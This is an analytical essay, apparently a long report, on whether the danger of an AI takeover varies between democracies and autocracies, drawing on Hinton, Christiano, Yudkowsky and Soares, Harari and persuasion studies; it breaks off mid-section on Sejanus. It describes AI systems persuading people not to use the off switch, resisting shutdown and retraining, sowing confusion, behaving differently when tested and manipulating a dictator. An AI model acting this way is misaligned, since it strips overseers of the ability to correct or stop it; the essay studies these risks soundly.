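# Whether the danger of AGI to human governance depends on the type of political regime

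## What Hinton claims and what would make it true

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. A superintelligence would be much more capable than the best people in nearly every field, including strategy and persuasion. Since 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has warned that a superintelligence might take control away from people. Hinton adds that every government has reason to fear this, whatever its politics. The historian Yuval Noah Harari shares the worry but thinks a dictatorship is easier for an AI to capture than a democracy, because the AI would need to manipulate fewer people.

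The disagreement matters for policy. According to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants democracies to keep as large a lead over autocracies as they can, so that they have room to slow down. If the form of government does not affect whether an AI escapes control, such a lead may still give democracies time, but a democracy that reached superintelligence first would be in as much danger from its own AI as an autocracy would be.

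### Hinton's statements, 2023 to 2026

Hinton left Google at the start of May 2023 and told a technology conference a few days later, "We're all in the same boat with respect to the existential threat," according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He reasoned that a takeover would be bad for everyone, so everyone ought to be able to cooperate on stopping it. Brown paraphrased him as saying that everyone faces the same risk. That phrase can mean the same harm or the same probability, and Hinton's words support only the first meaning.

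Hinton's next version of the argument came at a seminar in Stockholm, which *Seminar with Professor Geoffrey Hinton*, from the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences (IVA), dates to 5 December 2024. He remarked that the Chinese Communist Party does not want to lose power to an AI. This is a better argument than the one about the boat because it does not depend on rulers caring about humanity, or even about their own citizens. Even a party that answers to no electorate has a reason to oppose an AI takeover if it wants to keep ruling.

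In two interviews in July 2025, Hinton extended the point to all states. In One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), a podcast published on 24 July, he compared the situation to the Cold War, when the Soviet Union and the United States worked together to avoid a nuclear war while opposing each other nearly everywhere else. He did not expect a disarmament treaty for AI. He argued that nuclear weapons are good only for blowing things up, whereas AI has too many good uses for anyone to stop it, and that no state will open its servers to foreign inspectors. But he thought states could share research on making an AI benevolent. *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (Jin and Qian, 2025) reports an interview at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Hinton gave a keynote speech on 26 July. He said in the interview that any country that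 found a good way of preventing a takeover would gladly share it, since no country wants AI to take over.

Hinton's fullest statement, from December 2025, appears in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), a long conversation in which he said that no government wants AI to take over and that American and Chinese interests are aligned on this. He also explained why rivals could share safety research without giving away their lead. He thinks that making an AI smarter and making it not want control are more or less separate problems, so a national institute could test a technique on its own country's best model and publish the technique while keeping the model's workings secret. The scheme depends on that separation, which Hinton asserted without much argument. If a method for making an AI safe also made it more useful, or revealed how its makers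 had trained it, a government would have a motive to keep the method to itself.

In 2026 Hinton repeated the argument and grew more worried about how little time was left. *Geoffrey Hinton* (Stellar Moments, 2026) summarises a BBC interview dated 20 January in which he said again that neither the United States nor China wants an AI takeover, and estimated that superintelligence was about ten years away. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that he briefed US senators in September and afterwards told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. On 13 October he and about 400 other scientists published an open letter. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the letter as a call for an international body to set containment standards for AI models able to hack, and to record containment failures.

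Hinton's most recent statement comes from an interview on the American television programme *Firing Line*, which the Chinese news site 观察者网 published in translation on 21 November as *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026). Hinton said he used to think superintelligence was ten or twenty years off, but people inside the large technology companies had since told him that it might arrive within the next few years and that nobody knows how to control it.

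### Three claims that are easy to run together

These statements contain two claims. The capability claim is that a sufficiently capable AI that sought control could threaten any government. The shared-interest claim is that every government wants to prevent an AI takeover because each would lose power. Readers often infer a third, stronger claim, the equal-risk claim, which is that regime type makes no difference to the probability of a takeover.

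Hinton plainly makes the capability claim. He told Zhao that an AI much smarter than people "will be able to take over if it wants to", and he made no exception for any kind of state. He makes the shared-interest claim just as plainly, and more often. None of the statements above contains the equal-risk claim, so it is best treated as the strong reading of Hinton's position, which he may or may not accept.

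Hinton seems not to have considered closely whether the danger depends on the type of regime. On the One Decision podcast, Sir Richard Dearlove, a former head of the British intelligence service MI6, asked him whether AI tends to push societies towards autocracy. Hinton replied that he had not heard the argument before and had not really thought about it, though he added that AI did seem to be heading that way, since oligarchs control so much of it. Dearlove was asking how AI affects regimes, rather than how regimes affect the risk from AI, but it would be odd for someone with a settled view on the second question never to have come across the first.

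One of Hinton's own remarks counts against equal risk. When Zhao asked whether a handful of technology giants might create a new sort of dictatorship, he answered that the trouble lay less in the number of companies than in "the political system those companies are living in". He said Google had behaved fairly responsibly while he worked there, but that American AI companies now did what the president wanted because they feared punishment. If politics affects how carefully companies build and release AI, it may well affect how likely they are to build an AI that escapes.

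A little notation shows how the capability claim and the equal-risk claim come apart. Let *R* stand for a country's regime type, and let an "attempt" mean that an AI capable enough to threaten the government exists there and tries to take control. Then:

P(takeover | *R*) = P(attempt | *R*) × P(success | attempt, *R*)

Hinton's argument concerns the last term, the chance that an attempt succeeds. If the AI is far more capable than the people opposing it, it is almost certain to succeed under any constitution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt would succeed 95% of the time against a democracy and 99% of the time against an autocracy, a small difference. Suppose also that the chance of an attempt is 5% in the democracy and 10% in the autocracy, perhaps because engineers in the autocracy are more afraid to report a fault. The overall probabilities are then 4.75% and 9.9%, so the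 autocracy runs about twice the risk, even though Hinton is right that neither government could defend itself well. One could as easily choose numbers that favour the autocracy. Hinton's claim about capability does not settle whether the type of regime matters, because it leaves open how likely an attempt is under each.

The argument also leaves open what happens when the AI is not overwhelmingly capable. An AI somewhat better than people at persuasion and hacking might beat some governments and lose to others, so its chance of success could vary a good deal with the type of regime. How much regime type matters therefore depends partly on how capable the AI is when it first tries to take control.

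The equal-risk claim would be true if regime type had no effect on either term, or if its effects cancelled out by coincidence. It would also be true if a takeover anywhere soon became a takeover everywhere, because every country would then face the same probability. But the size of that shared probability could still depend on how the country where the AI first escaped was governed. Constantin reports that Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades at 10% to 20%, and that he told the *Guardian* he meant to point to a serious risk and was not predicting anything specific. This estimate, his best known, is for the whole species, so it can't be used to compare countries.

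The shared-interest claim has its own weakness, since a government with every reason to fear a takeover may still not act because it thinks the danger is remote. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) argues that this roughly describes Beijing, where policymakers worry more about social instability, or a mass movement strong enough to topple the Communist Party, than about an AI that slips out of human control. On that account, the party fears that AI will lead to it losing power to people. The public record in both capitals is mixed. President Xi Jinping warned of a "loss of control" in June 2026, and in September President Trump dismissed warnings of an AI threat as a "sick conspiracy", according to CBS News.

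Hinton's preferred remedy makes the claim even harder to apply. He wants engineers to give a superintelligence something like maternal instincts, so that it cares about people as a mother cares about her baby. GZERO Media (2025), summarising a television interview with him, suggests that discovering how to do this in either the United States or China could lead to real cooperation between them. But people would be in the baby's position, and Hinton admits that the heads of technology companies will dislike that because they expect to stay in charge. Politicians might dislike it for the same reason. A ruler who opposes an AI takeover in order to keep power has little to gain from an AI that is kind but more powerful than the ruler. Governments may therefore all want to avoid a hostile superintelligence but not agree on what they would accept instead.

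### Takeover by an AI and misuse by a ruler

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an international panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term similarly, for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way of regaining it. The cause most often proposed is a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Such an AI need not be hostile to people. Hinton expects a much smarter system to take control mainly because that is the way "to get stuff done", as he put it in an interview that Ma reports.

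An AI takeover is a kind of loss of control in which AI systems, rather than people, come to make the decisions that govern a society, whether openly or behind human figureheads. A program that copied itself across the internet faster than anyone could delete it would be out of control, and might do great damage, without governing anything. The distinction matters for comparing regimes because a state might be bad at preventing an AI system from escaping but good at stopping an escaped system from gaining political power, or the reverse.

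In *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded for the Nobel Prize organisation on 6 December 2024, Hinton distinguished the danger of AI taking over from nearer dangers in which "People are still in charge, but they're misusing it." His examples of misuse were fake videos and cyberattacks. A year later he added surveillance, saying that any government in control of AI, whether American or Chinese, can very easily suppress dissent.

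He expects governments to cooperate against an AI takeover but not against most misuse. Their interests are opposed on cyberattacks, fake videos and autonomous weapons, and he told Zhao that there is "no way they're going to cooperate" on these. He thinks they will cooperate to stop people using AI to design new viruses, which is also misuse, because an epidemic threatens all of them. On this view, states cooperate against whatever endangers every government at once. A dictator who uses AI to watch the population endangers that population, and perhaps neighbouring countries, but does not threaten dictators in general.

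From outside, an AI takeover might look for years like people using their power lazily or badly. The practical test is whether a human decision to overrule the AI would take effect. For example, a president might approve whatever an AI system recommends. If the president or anyone else could still reject the advice or switch the system off, people would still hold power. If nobody could, because the army, the banks and the flow of information all depended on the system and it resisted correction, an AI takeover would have happened even though the president still signed every decree.

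### Regime type and state capacity

Regime type means how rulers gain, keep and lose power. Regimes range from liberal democracy to one-party rule and personalist rule, in which one leader, rather than a party or an army, controls appointments and policy. They also differ in their number of veto holders, the people or bodies who must agree before a decision takes effect. A democracy with a strong legislature and independent courts has several, while a personalist ruler tries to have none.

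State capacity, as distinct from regime type, is a government's ability to learn what is happening, decide, and carry out its decisions. It varies among both democracies and autocracies. Denmark and China both have capable states, though only Denmark is a democracy. Liberia is a democracy with a weak state; a sitting president lost the 2023 election and left office, but the government struggles to provide basic services across much of the country. South Sudan is an autocracy with a weak state, and its leaders have repeatedly postponed its first national election. Anyone who credits democracy for the difference between Denmark and South Sudan has confused regime type with state capacity. The same mistake is easy to make about AI, because spotting a rogue system and cutting off its computing power require a capable state, whether it is democratic or autocratic.

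The most widely used measure of regime type comes from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg. The institute asks several experts on each country to rate its institutions, then uses a statistical model to combine their ratings. V-Dem sorts countries into four classes. In a closed autocracy, citizens cannot choose their chief executive or legislature in multiparty elections. An electoral autocracy holds such elections, but they are not free and fair, or citizens lack the freedoms of speech and association that would make them meaningful. An electoral democracy has both free and fair multiparty elections and those freedoms. A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that restrain the executive, and it protects individual rights under the law.

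V-Dem classifies China as a closed autocracy and Russia as an electoral autocracy. In its March 2026 report, which covers 2025, it classifies the United States as an electoral democracy, after more than fifty years as a liberal democracy. On V-Dem's measure, the United States has recently lost some of the restraints on executive power that are supposed to make a democracy harder to capture. This complicates the comparison between the United States and China that Hinton and most other writers have in mind, because the two countries lead AI development and often stand for democracy and autocracy in general. They also differ in wealth, access to computing power and how their AI companies work, so a difference in how well they control AI would not by itself show that regime type was the cause.

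V-Dem's four classes also do not separate one-party from one-person rule, the distinction that matters most for Harari's argument. A state run by a disciplined party committee and a state run by one man and his relatives can both count as closed autocracies.

For each mechanism by which politics might affect the danger, we can ask whether regime type changes the probability of a takeover, the time available to respond, or only who loses power. If a country's press exposes a failing AI six months earlier, the country gains time, but how much that time helps depends on whether anybody knows how to use it. If officials hide the failure, the country may lose that time and a takeover may also become more likely. If Hinton's capability claim is right and nothing else varies between regimes, the form of government would determine only whether a party, a family or an electorate loses power to the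 AI.

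## Why an AI of sufficient capability might defeat any government

Hinton's claim that a sufficiently capable AI could take power from any government starts from how an AI plans. An AI with a goal works out intermediate goals, or subgoals, that lead to it. On the One Decision podcast, Hinton gave the example of an AI that has to get from Britain to North America and can work out for itself that it must first get to an airport. Developers can't simply remove this ability, because an AI without it would be little use for any task with more than one step.

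### From a goal to control

Some subgoals help with almost any goal. An AI can't finish its task if somebody switches it off, and it could finish most tasks faster with more money, computing power or authority. AIs with very different goals would therefore have reason to seek the same means, a pattern AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence. Control over people and institutions is one of those means, so an AI could seek power without wanting it for its own sake.

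In an interview with *The Atlantic*, summarised by Mint, Hinton imagined telling an AI to reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent system might decide to do this efficiently by getting rid of people. A more intelligent one might realise that whoever gave the instruction wanted the world to be better for people. Greater intelligence could therefore prevent crude misreadings, but it would also make the AI better at finding subgoals. Hinton said that present systems mainly pursue whatever goal people give them, rather than people's well-being.

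This step is weaker than it can sound, because an AI might never seek control even if control would be useful to it. Its task might have a natural end, for instance, or it might give great weight to staying within its instructions. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat power-seeking as dependent on a system's objectives and constraints, and note that a capable AI need not resist intervention. The rest of Hinton's argument applies only to an AI that does seek control.

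The people who can turn such an AI off are an obstacle to it. When one of the podcast's hosts asked whether we couldn't just turn it off at the wall, Hinton gave two answers. An AI more intelligent than people could persuade whoever was in charge of the switch that terrible things would happen if they used it. It might also interfere with the switch itself, since by then it would be allocating jobs to data centres and people would not understand what it was doing. An AI that was bad at persuasion might still succeed this way.

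Hinton thinks that words alone could be enough. "Trump managed to invade the Capitol without ever going there," he told the podcast. He was referring to 6 January 2021, when a crowd of Donald Trump's supporters broke into the US Congress after Trump had addressed them elsewhere in Washington. The example shows that someone can set off a physical attack by speaking. But Trump was the sitting president, with a following he had built over years, and Congress met again the same evening and certified his opponent's victory. An AI would need a comparable following or access to decision-makers, and its effect would have to last longer.

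Under any constitution, a government relies on people whom an AI could try to persuade. The constitution affects who they are and how many of them must agree. In one country they might be a company's engineers, its chief executive, a minister and a judge who hears the company's objections; in another, a party secretary and a general. A government could install an automatic cut-off that trips when a system misbehaves, but people would still have to define misbehaviour, maintain the mechanism and decide when to turn the system back on, and the AI could try to persuade them too.

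Hinton usually illustrates the gap in intelligence between people and future AI by comparing people to small children. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that future AI systems might control people as easily as an adult can bribe a three-year-old with sweets. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that by November 2026 he was asking how a relatively unintelligent human could supervise a far more intelligent system, which he likened to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult". He added that there are few examples in nature of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one.

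The adult in Hinton's comparison has advantages other than intelligence. An adult is bigger than a three-year-old, owns the house and has already bought the sweets, while an AI starts with only what people have given it or what it can take. Less intelligent people also often control more intelligent ones. Presidents and generals direct physicists who are smarter than they are, and guards control some prisoners who are smarter than they are. Hinton could fairly answer that these differences in intelligence are tiny compared with the one he expects between AI and humans. But his analogy only illustrates a large gap in intelligence, and gives no reason to think that such a gap would be enough on its own for an AI to take control.

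### The version in which the builder's politics do not matter

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take the argument furthest in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Soares told the online magazine Persuasion, in an interview titled *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, that if anyone builds an AI better than the best human at every mental task, the most likely outcome is that everybody on the planet dies.

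Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the danger doesn't depend on who builds the AI, because of how developers make modern AI. In ordinary software, a programmer can usually trace bad behaviour to some part of the code and correct it. Developers of a modern AI instead run a process that adjusts trillions of numbers, trillions of times, until the system performs well. They understand the process but not how the finished system works, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI as grown rather than built. Developers who can't inspect a system's goals can't be sure they gave it the right ones. An American company and a Chinese laboratory using the same methods would both have this problem. Neither could count on passing its political values on to a superintelligence, so on this account a democracy that won the race would have an AI no more democratic than its rival's.

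The book then argues that people would lose the conflict that followed, though Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how. They compare the situation to a chess game against a far stronger program, where an onlooker can't predict the program's moves but can predict with some confidence that it will win. If the comparison holds, a government could still lose even if it had thought of a defence against every takeover plan that people have come up with.

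Readers who accept that developers can't set an AI's goals precisely may still doubt the conclusion. An AI whose goals differ slightly from the intended ones might leave people alone, or obey them most of the time. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and survival would all fail in a species spread across the whole planet. But a comparison of forms of government doesn't depend on extinction, because an AI that took control without killing anyone would still have defeated the government.

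The book's title is a conditional, so its argument leaves room for politics to matter before anyone builds a superintelligence. A country's institutions may affect whether its companies build one, and whether its government would sign and keep the international ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore strongly support the shared-interest claim, but they support the equal-risk claim only for countries that have already built a superintelligence.

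### Christiano's Hinton Lectures

Paul Christiano made a less absolute case in November 2026. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI do what its makers intend. He was also head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026) lists three talks in Toronto from 9 to 11 November, on alignment, control of self-improving AI, and international coordination.

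In the opening lecture, Christiano defined an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" as people do today, and in which Donald Trump would have no more chance of stopping them than a private citizen has of stopping the US military (Christiano and Wiblin 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). On this definition, high office would not help anyone stop the AI systems after a takeover, though it may help a great deal before one.

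Paul Christiano put the chance of a takeover at about even if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hoped the true figure was much lower, because companies will not go at full speed, but still called the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. He also said that such numbers are subjective opinions with no quantitative model behind them. His estimates have clearly risen, although the earlier and later ones don't describe exactly the same event. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published on 16 November, he said that the risk of a takeover over the next year was nearer 10% than 1%, and that without a slowdown there was perhaps a one in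 three chance of superintelligence within that year.

Christiano's account of how a government might lose is more political than Hinton's. He expects AI to have advantages in hacking, persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons, so the outcome would not depend on persuading the person who could switch it off. According to El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), he described an AI that takes over a company, spreads across the internet, absorbs other companies and recruits human allies, snowballing until it displaces people altogether. It would prefer people to be distracted and fewer of them to be watching. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that if progress continues as it has since 2018, in four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform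 the best people at everything and think far faster.

Such an AI would behave like a faction, a familiar threat to governments, and would not need to convince everybody. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's point that an AI could play people with conflicting goals against each other and, if a government took drastic action to shut it down, create confusion about what was happening. Ordinary people would not know whether AI had caused the crisis, or whether the government or a technology company was abusing AI.

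This mechanism may work differently under different regimes. An elected government that wanted to close data centres might have to convince a legislature, the courts and the public that the emergency was real, and confusion would make that hard. A dictator would have fewer people to convince, but confusion in the dictator's own office would do more damage. Institutions therefore matter in Christiano's scenario as long as the AI needs allies and a government that understands what is going on could still threaten it.

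The most contested part of the argument is that a failure inside one company could grow until nobody could reverse it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), accepts this but suspects that many people do not. He lists several ways the growth might stop. An AI that had cheated its way to a high score might go no further once it had the score, it might assess the next step as too risky, or people might notice while they could still repair the damage. AI agents exceeded their bounds in several incidents during 2026, and Christiano argues, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, that the same failures in much more powerful systems could do irreversible harm.

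### How wide the gap has to be

Hinton, Yudkowsky and Soares, and Christiano all describe a limiting case, in which AI is so much more capable than humans that a second signature on an order, an independent court or a suspicious press no longer changes the outcome. How quickly an improving AI approaches that limit depends on how much harder each additional safeguard makes its task.

Yudkowsky and Soares's chess comparison can also show why the size of the capability gap matters. The best chess programs beat every human player from an even start, but a grandmaster with an extra queen can beat the best program, because a large enough advantage in material makes up for weaker play. Governments also start with large advantages, such as armies, police, power stations, and the legal right to seize a data centre. The argument holds only for an AI capable enough to overcome these advantages in any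 state. Nobody has measured how capable that is, and the threshold may well be higher for a rich state with a working army than for a poor one in a civil war.

The timing of the AI's attempt also matters. An AI that expected to become stronger would have reason to wait until its chance of success was high everywhere. But waiting is risky, since its developers might retrain it or replace it with a newer model that has different goals. An AI that feared replacement might act early, while the gap was still moderate and a government's institutions could defeat it. Hinton's argument has little bearing on that case.

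### What the persuasion experiments measured

Researchers have tested whether existing AI systems change people's minds, though they can't test a superintelligence, and Hinton relies on such work. TechRadar's *AI pioneer warns that machines are better at emotional manipulation* quotes him as saying that AI is about as good as a person at manipulating people, and better if both can see the target's Facebook page. He thinks AI learned this by predicting the next word in web documents, many of which people wrote to manipulate others.

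His Facebook remark fits the results of an experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), in which 900 Americans debated a topic online with either a person or GPT-4, an AI model that OpenAI released in 2023. When GPT-4 received a few facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, it was the more persuasive debater 64% of the time, excluding debates where the two were equally persuasive. Without those facts, it did about as well as a person.

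*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Science* in December 2025, reports a far larger test by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues. Its three experiments involved 76,977 people in Britain and 19 AI models, which argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared those whom an AI had tried to persuade with a control group. When the researchers combined the methods that worked best, the AI shifted opinion by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among people who had initially disagreed. A month later, more than a third of the effect of a conversation remained.

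The study gives less support to Hinton's assumption that a smarter AI will be much more persuasive. Extra training aimed at persuasion increased a model's effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Model size mattered less, with a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training adding about 1.6 points. If that trend continued, a thousandfold increase would add about 5 points, which would help an election campaign but fall far short of controlling people's minds. Personal information about the listener added less than a point, far less than the experiment by Salvi and colleagues would suggest. The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made those claims less accurate.

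*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, a paper by Hause Lin and colleagues in *Nature*, reports experiments on real elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans talked to an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The AI that supported Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one that supported Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the effect on opposition voters was much larger, at about 10 points. The American figures may be smaller because most people had already made up their minds about both candidates. A head of government who has dealt with a subject for years may be similarly hard to persuade about it.

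In a 2026 experiment reported in *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies*, Thomas Costello and colleagues had 2,724 Americans talk to an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. With its safety restrictions removed, the AI was as good at increasing belief in the theory as at reducing it, and people trusted AI more after talking to the version that argued for the conspiracy. But a second conversation that corrected the false claims undid the damage. This suggests that a misled government official could recover if someone else can speak to them in time.

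### From a survey answer to a minister's decision

All these experiments measured what people said they believed after a short conversation, when little depended on their answer. But a minister or general who has to decide whether to shut down an AI has staff and rivals, may have intelligence reports that contradict the AI, and can lose their career by getting it wrong.

A change in an official's willingness to act also does not always change the official's decision. Suppose a general's willingness to order a shutdown is 80 out of 100, and the general will give the order at anything above 50. A loss of 10 points, the effect in Canada and Poland, would not change the decision. If the general had started at 55, the same loss would prevent the shutdown. We cannot determine from an experiment's average effect how many officials would be near the threshold when deciding whether to order a shutdown.

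In other respects, the experiments may understate the danger. They lasted minutes, whereas an AI that advised a minister every day for two years could learn what the minister trusts and fears, and build a record of good advice. It could also choose when to act and whom to target, since it would not need to sway the average official if one well-placed person were enough. It would often be asking people to do nothing, which is easier than persuading them to act. Shutting down an AI that ran hospitals and banks would do harm, so some of its arguments against a shutdown would be true.

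Direct evidence about officials is thinner and mostly older. Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) pooled 162 comparisons from experiments on both political elites and ordinary citizens. The two groups responded more alike than political scientists tend to assume, which is a reason to doubt that ministers are immune to what works on voters. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reported three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more inclined to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. This is evidence against the idea that officials defer to a computer simply because it is a computer, but the experiments did not test how they would treat an adviser that had been right for years.

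This work supports Hinton's claim that AI is already about as persuasive as people, and in some settings more so. It doesn't show that AI can talk an informed official out of using an off switch, and it provides little evidence that persuasive power grows without limit as models improve. The argument that AI could take over would be fairly weak if it depended on persuasion alone. Christiano's version is stronger because persuasion is only one of several advantages the AI would have.

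### Intelligence and power

The main objection to this argument is that intelligence is not power. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make this objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By power they mean the ability to change one's environment. In their view, people owe their power mostly to tools and accumulated knowledge, since human brains have changed little in thousands of years. They see AI as another such tool, one that also makes its users more powerful. A government facing a dangerous AI would have AI systems of its own.

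They also doubt that an AI would get much power. Organisations adopt new technology slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, and they normally require a system to perform well on small matters before they trust it with large ones. Even a brilliant adviser can only make recommendations, while somebody else signs the order and controls the budget, and a regulator or a court may overrule them both.

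Narayanan and Kapoor make the testable prediction that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They complain that participants in the usual experiments have little or nothing to lose, so the results reveal little about whether an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, goes a small way towards addressing this complaint. The researchers paid 1,242 Americans to take part in an online quiz, in which either a person or an AI tried to steer some of them towards particular answers, sometimes wrong ones. Participants went along with the AI about 8 percentage points more often than with the human persuaders, who could earn a bonus for succeeding, and those the AI misled lost money. But the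 sums were small, and the participants had no colleagues to ask.

The objection has become somewhat weaker in 2026. Christiano cited a Center for AI Safety benchmark, which Infobae describes, of freelance jobs that take a person about 10 hours. A year earlier, AI systems completed fewer than 2% of the jobs acceptably; they now complete around 40%. He also said that AI made more progress in mathematics in October 2026 than the field had made in the previous decade. Narayanan and Kapoor could correctly reply that intelligence is still distinct from power, since people set the tasks and decide what to do with the results. But it has become harder to argue that AI will stay close to the level of a skilled person with good tools.

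An AI's intelligence may become power because people hand it authority. Astral Codex Ten's *How Could AI Kill All Humans?* describes an AI that gains power by waiting. It behaves well, companies deploy it everywhere, and it takes over most jobs. The people who still have work, perhaps including senators, use it as an adviser that does most of their work for them. Institutions come to depend on the AI, so it never has to overpower them.

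As a safeguard, Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to demand evidence of reliability before they go this far. But a good record is weaker evidence for an AI than for most technologies, because an AI might behave better when it is being tested. According to Gibbs, Christiano said in his third lecture that AI systems can become aware that people are testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for. Years of satisfactory service could therefore come from a trustworthy system or from one waiting for an opportunity to misbehave.

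Others accept that AI may become very capable but think people would still win. In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, Shapira debates the security specialist Zack Korman, who says that humanity could "trivially defeat a country of Einsteins in a data center". When Shapira raises the number to a billion minds running at ten times human speed, Korman does not change his answer. He expects security failures that do harm without ending everything, which would give people time to learn and respond, with a drone strike on the data centre if necessary. Stephen Casper, an AI governance researcher who is joining the Harvard Kennedy School, is also relatively unworried about a rogue superintelligence, but he tells Shapira in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE* that he fears a handful of companies using very powerful AI in a way that leaves the public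 enfeebled.

Korman's answer depends on how fast AI improves between the first serious failure and the point when nobody can respond. Christiano thinks AI could go from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. In that time, a government would have to notice the failure, understand it, and overcome the objections of everyone who relied on the system. Many legislatures struggle to pass a budget that quickly. If the change takes ten years instead, there is time for several failures and responses, and institutions matter much more.

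Differences between political regimes matter most in the situation Narayanan and Kapoor describe, where the AI is an adviser and people still hold power. How far it can mislead a government there depends on who listens to it, whom else they consult, and whether anyone can overrule them. Harari's claim that a single ruler is easier to manipulate than a whole system of government is about this situation.

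## Whether rule by one person is easier to capture

Harari set out his argument at length in *Nexus* (2024), a history of how societies gather and use information. He treats dictatorship and democracy as ways of organising information as well as kinds of politics. In a dictatorship, information flows to one centre, which makes the decisions. Companies, courts, local governments and private associations make many decisions themselves in a democracy, and much of what they know never passes through the central government.

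An AI trying to take over a state ruled by one person has a single target. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with the magazine *Noema* before the US election of November 2024, Harari says that whoever controls an autocrat controls the whole state, and that courtiers have always known how to control one. He thinks autocrats are easy to manipulate because they tend to be paranoid. He says that learning to manipulate Vladimir Putin or Nicolás Maduro, then the president of Venezuela, would be "like stealing candy from a baby" for an AI.

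He adds that autocrats have always feared their subordinates more than their people. No Roman emperor lost his throne to a democratic revolution, but generals, governors and relatives killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. A capable AI would be the most powerful subordinate a ruler had ever employed. In an essay for *Wired*, Harari writes that terror, which dictatorships use to keep people obedient, would not work on an AI. If a chatbot on the Russian internet criticised Putin, the security services could not imprison it or threaten its family.

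*Nexus* includes a thought experiment about how an algorithm might take over a dictatorship. A security algorithm wakes the dictator to report that the defence minister is about to have him killed, and asks for permission to kill the minister first. The dictator has no time to check. If he believes the algorithm, it can get rid of anyone by accusing them, but if he ignores the warning, he may be killed. The algorithm doesn't need its own army because it can use the dictator's fear of the people around him.

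Harari partly agrees with Hinton. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he says that people in every country have an interest in preventing AI from trapping them in illusions, which is close to the shared-interest claim. He rejects the equal-risk claim because he expects that an AI that had won over an American president would face opposition from Congress, the courts and others. His argument depends on two premises: that a single person is easier to win over than a group, and that winning over the ruler is enough to control the state.

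### Tiberius and Sejanus

In *Nexus*, Harari writes that the easiest way for an AI to seize power is by "ingratiating itself with some paranoid Tiberius". Tiberius ruled the Roman Empire from AD 14 to 37, and Lucius Aelius Sejanus, the commander of the Praetorian Guard, gained power in much the same way, by winning the emperor's trust.

The Guard was the emperor's bodyguard and the main armed force in the city of Rome. Sejanus moved its scattered units into one camp and chose its officers himself, which gave him about 12,000 soldiers whose careers depended on him. With Sejanus's encouragement, Tiberius left Rome for good in AD 26 and eventually settled on the island of Capri. Sejanus could then control who visited the emperor and, because soldiers carried most of the letters, what the emperor read.

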